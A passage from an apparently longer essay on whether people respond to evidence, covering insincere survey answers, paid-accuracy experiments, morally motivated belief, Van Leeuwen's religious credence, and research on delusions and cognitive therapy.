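Much of the evidence that people ignore facts comes from surveys, where they face no penalty for a false answer. Someone who tells a pollster that a politician runs a secret crime ring may believe it. She may instead be joking, ticking boxes at random or showing which side she is on, in which case we can't use her answer to learn how evidence affects belief.

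### Photographs, bleach and raccoons

After Donald Trump's first inauguration, Americans argued over whether it had drawn the biggest crowd in the event's history. Schaffner and Luks showed people a photograph of that inauguration and one of Barack Obama's first, and asked which photograph had more people in it. Obama's crowd was visibly larger, but a substantial minority of Trump voters picked the Trump photograph, a mistake that Clinton voters and independents rarely made. Levy, who later replicated the study with Robert Ross, finds it very implausible that these voters saw more people in that photograph. He takes their answer as expressive responding, which means giving a survey answer to show support for a side rather than to report a belief.

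Jokes and carelessness can distort surveys too. In 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that 4% of Americans said they were ingesting bleach to treat or prevent Covid. Litman and colleagues repeated the survey with extra questions to catch insincere answers. Some respondents claimed to have died of a heart attack, or to be able to name every senator in history from memory. After the researchers removed these people, along with those who later explained that they had swallowed a cleaning product by accident or clicked "yes" by mistake, there were no sincere reports of drinking bleach on purpose.

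False answers matter most when the true figure is tiny. Suppose 1,000 people take a survey, none of them has drunk bleach, and 50 are joking or not reading the questions. If 40 of those 50 say they have drunk bleach, the researchers will report a rate of 4%. The same 40 answers would make little difference to a question on which the public is evenly split.

Ross, Levy and colleagues checked for insincere answers by asking about an invented conspiracy theory, that the Canadian army was secretly engineering giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries. Of 1,044 participants, 104 endorsed it. Of these 104, 68% also said that man-made global warming was a hoax, compared with 14% of the other 940. Excluding the 104 lowers the overall figure for the hoax theory from about 19% to 14%, so most of the people who called global warming a hoax had not endorsed the raccoon theory. For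 stranger theories, such as the claim that 5G phone towers spread coronavirus, the number of sincere believers was close to zero. The check is imperfect, since someone who thinks governments are capable of anything might sincerely believe the raccoon theory.

Levy also considers whether people act on their stated beliefs. According to the "Pizzagate" theory, senior Democrats were abusing children at a particular pizzeria in Washington. If the polls were accurate, several hundred thousand believers lived within an easy drive of it, including thousands of gun owners, yet hardly any of them acted. Lopez and Hillygus flagged 55% of those who said they believed the theory as probably insincere. Levy suspects that others were absorbed in an exciting fantasy and mistook it for a belief, such as people who argue that someone planned the pandemic because "delta omicron" is an anagram of "media control".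 But people can make terrible arguments sincerely, as Carpenter may well have done with his geometry at the Bedford Canal.

### Paying for correct answers

If partisans give false answers to support their side, a small reward for accuracy should reveal what they really think. Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber tested this in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015) by asking factual questions, such as how the economy had done under a particular president. Small payments for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. When they also paid people for admitting they didn't know, the gap shrank by about 80%. They concluded that the parties' apparent disagreement about facts may be mostly illusory.

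Other researchers doubt that expressive responding is so common. *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?* (2018), by Adam Berinsky, found little sign of it among Americans who endorsed political rumours. Payments are also hard to interpret, because they reward people for giving the answer they expect the researcher to mark as correct. Suppose a woman is 70% confident that unemployment rose, but 90% confident that the researchers will use official figures showing that it fell. She can expect to earn more by answering "fell", though she hasn't changed her mind. Levy agrees that much of the evidence for expressive responding can be interpreted in other ways. He finds the photographs more compelling, since anyone could see the answer in them.

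The results of paying for "don't know" suggest that many partisans have no firm belief to hide. Someone who has never thought about unemployment under a past president may give the answer that favours her party in an unpaid survey, but say "don't know" if she is paid for it. So unpaid surveys probably exaggerate how firmly people hold false political beliefs, but this doesn't mean those people privately accept the truth. Payment also doesn't remove all bias. Michael Thaler rewarded his participants for accuracy, and they still trusted messages more when the messages favoured their party.

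### What people say about their own grounds

Some people readily admit that evidence is not their only reason for believing something. *Distinct Profiles for Beliefs About Religion Versus Science* (Metz, Liquin and Lombrozo, 2023) reports three studies with 707 participants from the 12 American states with the highest proportions of evangelical Christians. In the first, people rated 19 possible reasons for accepting a claim, such as "There is good scientific evidence for it" and "My heart tells me it's true". When thinking about religion, they gave more weight to scripture, intuition, morality and the opinions of loved ones, and less to scientific evidence, than when thinking about science. They valued an idea's power to explain things about equally in both cases.

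People might simply be surer of one kind of belief than the other. In the second study, the researchers therefore asked each of 118 people about a religious belief and a scientific belief that she held about equally strongly, such as that there is a God and that the moon causes tides. On a seven-point scale, people rated the religious belief 1.4 points higher for personal importance and about 0.6 points lower for openness to revision. (The matching was imperfect, since only 51 of them had given the two beliefs identical ratings.)

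The third study added disputed scientific subjects, including vaccines, evolution and climate change. People who rejected the scientific consensus rated themselves 1.1 points less open to changing their minds than people who accepted it, and were more likely to give religious reasons. But only 41 people chose a belief that went against the consensus, across five subjects. Disbelief in religious claims looked more like a scientific belief. People who chose a statement such as "There is no God" rated it as less important to them than believers rated their own beliefs, and said they were more open to revising it.

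These ratings are people's predictions about themselves, and such predictions can be badly wrong. Before the wager, Hampden would surely have agreed with one of the statements they rated, "If I discovered strong evidence that not-X, I would change my belief," yet the result did not change his mind.

Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found that people who reason towards a conclusion they like do not always believe they are being objective. Kunda had thought that such people need to believe this. They asked 347 people about claims such as that God exists, that genetically modified food is safe and that people have free will. Participants said which claims they believed, which ones their evidence favoured, and whether believing each claim would make them a better or more helpful person.

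People usually followed what they took to be their evidence, believing 90% of the claims it favoured and 17% of the rest. But among the fifth of claims with the highest moral value, they believed 43% of those their evidence did not favour, and generally felt justified in doing so. Claims with evenly balanced evidence counted as not favoured, so some of these people may have been believing where the evidence leaves a question open, which William James defended. In the larger of the two studies, believers also divided the credit for each belief among several possible reasons, giving on average 59% to evidence, 16% to its moral benefits and 12% to benefits such as an easier life or being liked.

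In another experiment, people read about one of two real studies of tipping in restaurants. The studies used very similar methods, but one found that ethnic minorities tipped less than white customers and the other found no difference. The researchers expected people to be harder on the first, because a mistaken belief in its finding would do more harm. People who reasoned in this way recognised that moral concerns had influenced them, and approved of this influence.

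People allow others the same latitude. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2020), in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, found that participants sometimes required less evidence for a morally good belief than for a morally risky one, as when a loyal friend demands more proof than a stranger would before accepting that someone is guilty of a crime. At other times, participants treated the moral benefit itself as a reason to believe. Yet in an earlier survey by other researchers, 78% of people agreed with statements such as that they considered it important to justify their beliefs with rational arguments and evidence. So many people seem to accept Clifford's rule in general but make exceptions for their friends.

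These attitudes may affect how people reason. In the doctoral dissertation *Believe What You Will*, Jettinghoff (2025) found a self-serving bias among people who approved of letting social and emotional goals guide their beliefs, but not among people who disapproved. But when the motive was moral, even people who claimed to care only about evidence were more willing to count an anecdote as evidence if it supported the conclusion they preferred. A defender of Bayesian reasoning could reply that an anecdote is weak evidence for everyone, and that people may just be more likely to notice this when they dislike the conclusion.

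Approving of a loyal belief is different from being able to adopt it at will. PsyPost's *People judge others to be more able to change their beliefs* (2020) describes research in which participants thought other people had more control over their beliefs than they themselves had over their own. Corey Cusimano, who led the research, thought the feeling of having little control was probably closer to the truth, but that psychologists had not settled the matter. *Psychological Freedom, Rationality, and the Naive Theory of Reasoning*, by Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues, reports later experiments on what people think others can believe. Participants thought others could easily adopt a belief that their evidence supports, but could adopt an irrational one only by manipulating what they consider, for example by forgetting or suppressing part of the evidence. This popular theory resembles the two-stage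 account of belief change but supports it only weakly, since popular theories of the mind can be mistaken.

### Are there two kinds of belief?

Beliefs that people admit to holding partly out of loyalty may not be beliefs in the ordinary sense. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen argues that many religious professions express a separate attitude, which he calls religious credence (unrelated to credence as a degree of confidence). He contrasts it with factual belief, such as the belief that there is a ditch in front of you. In Philosophy Talk's *Theological Correctness Part II*, he writes that factual beliefs can guide what people do in any setting, and that contrary evidence tends to extinguish them. Religious credence works more like imagination. As Metz and colleagues summarise the theory, people can elaborate on a credence freely, as they would on a story, they accept it from special authorities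 such as priests, and they see acting on it as virtuous.

Van Leeuwen, in *Response Overview*, says that people can hold a religious idea as a factual belief, or a non-religious idea as a credence. In *The wide angle*, Van Leeuwen (2026) argues that polarization over climate change arises partly because claims that people should treat as factual beliefs have become badges of identity. On this view, temperature records may not change the mind of a man who denies climate change, because he is not using the claim to keep track of the climate.

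The psychologist Joseph Sommer (2026) argues in *In the Mind or in the World* that the difference lies in the world rather than the mind, because the evidence for some beliefs is more local than for others. Anyone can look for the ditch, so people soon agree about it. The evidence about a religion or an economic policy is scattered, so someone can reasonably suspect that an objection she can't answer has an answer somewhere else. Sommer explains inconsistent behaviour in a similar way. Some research suggests that religious people behave better on Sundays, which Van Leeuwen's supporters could take as evidence that religious credence is confined to religious settings. Sommer can answer that church is where people encounter reminders of their religion. But he concedes that scattered evidence does not readily explain why religious ideas have so little effect on people's other conclusions. Nor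 does it explain why English speakers tend to say that they "believe" God exists but "think" aspirin isn't a cure.

Levy agrees with Sommer that there is only one kind of belief, but thinks scattered evidence explains less than deference to trusted sources does. He also points out that people often learn little more than a slogan. For example, many people with some college education in evolution accept that all life has a common ancestor, but still reason about species in ways that contradict the theory. They sincerely believe in evolution but don't know what follows from it. Levy suggests that many religious ideas are similarly thin. Where neither explanation works, he thinks people are insincere or mistaken about what they believe.

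The survey by Metz and colleagues is a problem for Sommer. One of the scientific beliefs that people said they were readier to revise was that the centre of the earth is very hot, and the evidence for that is very far from local. Deference explains this better. Most people learned about the earth's core from scientists and would presumably follow if scientists changed their minds, whereas a believer who relies on scripture does not expect scripture to change. Van Leeuwen's theory explains the result equally well, so the survey gives no reason to prefer either his theory or Levy's.

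People's everyday judgments favour Van Leeuwen somewhat. Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025), in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, ran three studies with 1,843 Americans. In their illustration, Jane and Jack both believe that a Republican will win the next election. Jane has studied the research on American politics, while Jack's belief signals his loyalty to his friends. Participants distinguished between these two kinds of believer, even when both believed the same thing with the same certainty, and expected them to behave differently. Vesga and colleagues call this only indirect support for two kinds of belief in the mind, since people could be wrong about how minds work. Levy could also say that Jack has an ordinary belief that he formed for a bad reason.

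Watching what people do when they stand to lose something by being wrong would be more revealing. A parent who calls vaccines poison but quietly has her own children vaccinated would be a good candidate for Van Leeuwen's second attitude, while Charles Laughead, who lost his job over the flood prophecy, would not. Even if Van Leeuwen is right about most professed religious and political beliefs, that would only mean we should stop calling some unresponsive attitudes factual beliefs. It would not show that people respond well to evidence about religion and politics.

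### Delusions

Insincerity is a poor explanation for delusions, because some people act on them. People with the Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a husband or wife, and in a review of 260 cases, 18% had attacked the supposed impostor. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines delusions as "not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". If that were literally true, and delusions are beliefs, some beliefs would not respond to evidence at all.

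Flores (2021), in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness*, argues that patients with delusions keep the capacity to respond to evidence, but that other things mask it. She accepts that they resist evidence to an extraordinary degree. Her first argument is that patients engage with the evidence. A woman known as J.K., who believed she was dead, agreed that she could feel her heart beating and that her doctors wouldn't be able to feel theirs if they were dead. She concluded that her own death must be an exception. This is bad reasoning, but she understood that her heartbeat was a problem for her view.

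Some patients also avoid evidence. The writer Esmé Weijun Wang, who for a time believed that she was dead, recalled avoiding signs that she was alive because they pointed to her insanity. Flores argues that people would have little reason to avoid evidence that could not affect them. Wang's avoidance shows that she felt the force of the evidence, but not that she could have changed her mind as far as it required.

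The case that best supports Flores is that of a patient known as LU, who also said she was dead. Her doctors asked how she had known that her grandmother was dead. LU answered that her grandmother's eyes were closed and she wasn't moving. LU then admitted that she was moving and talking, and became less certain that she was dead. Within a week the delusion seemed to have gone. The conversation may have cured her, but delusions often fade by themselves, and we can't tell from one case which happened. Other research has found that patients with schizophrenia are less convinced of their delusions at times of day when they are with other people. Flores suggests that other people supply counterevidence, but their company might just be calming or distracting.

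If the capacity is there, something must usually stop it from working. Flores identifies several possible obstacles, one of which is a recurring strange experience. Capgras patients can recognise a familiar face but don't feel the warmth that normally goes with it, so something seems wrong every time they look.

A calculation shows how this could sustain a delusion. Suppose a man starts with odds of 1 to 1,000,000 that an impostor has replaced his wife. He thinks the missing feeling is 1,000 times more likely with an impostor than with his wife. After one look, the odds should be 1 to 1,000, so he should still be nearly sure she is his wife. If he treats a second look as new evidence, the odds become even, and after a third look they are 1,000 to 1 in favour of an impostor. But the later looks add almost no evidence, because the same brain damage would remove the feeling every time. Real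 patients are unlikely to reason with numbers. Most researchers also think something besides the strange experience is needed to produce a delusion.

Patients also have a motive to keep their delusions. To give one up, a patient has to accept that something has gone badly wrong with her own mind, and she loses her explanation for experiences that remain as strange as before.

Habits of reasoning matter too. Todd Woodward and colleagues found that people with schizophrenia revise strongly held beliefs less than other people do in response to contrary evidence, even on subjects unrelated to any delusion. They still revise them somewhat, and they respond normally to supporting evidence. The same group found that people with schizophrenia are also more willing to accept far-fetched explanations, which Flores thinks may explain the first result. Someone who can think of five ways an impostor might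 know about her honeymoon will be less surprised that he does, so for her the likelihood ratio is closer to 1 than it is for most people. If that ratio correctly reflects the possibilities she has considered, her final step may be rational, and her mistake would be taking those possibilities seriously.

### Therapies that test the belief

Cognitive behavioural therapy tests Flores's view more directly. The therapist helps the patient collect evidence about the delusion, consider other explanations and check the belief against experience. Flores cites reviews of trials which found that the therapy leads patients to hold their delusions less strongly and act on them less. Most of the effects were small to medium, and many patients did not improve. She also cites evidence that training people to spot their own reasoning biases helps.

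Improvement after therapy doesn't prove that the evidence was responsible, because patients also receive hours of sympathetic attention. A trial by Daniel Freeman and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2021, partly addressed this problem. The researchers randomly assigned 130 patients with persistent delusions of persecution to six months of either befriending or a programme called Feeling Safe, which includes going into feared situations to learn that they are safe. By the end, patients in Feeling Safe were about 11 points less convinced of their delusions, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those in the befriending group.

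Company alone therefore can't explain the improvement. But the programme also treated problems such as worry and poor sleep, so the trial doesn't show how much of the effect came from evidence. Flores would expect both parts to help, since a patient who sleeps better and worries less may be more able to take in what she sees. Her theory has more trouble explaining the patients who don't improve. She can say that something is still masking their capacity to respond to evidence, but researchers can't tell a masked capacity from a missing one unless they can identify the obstacle and remove it.
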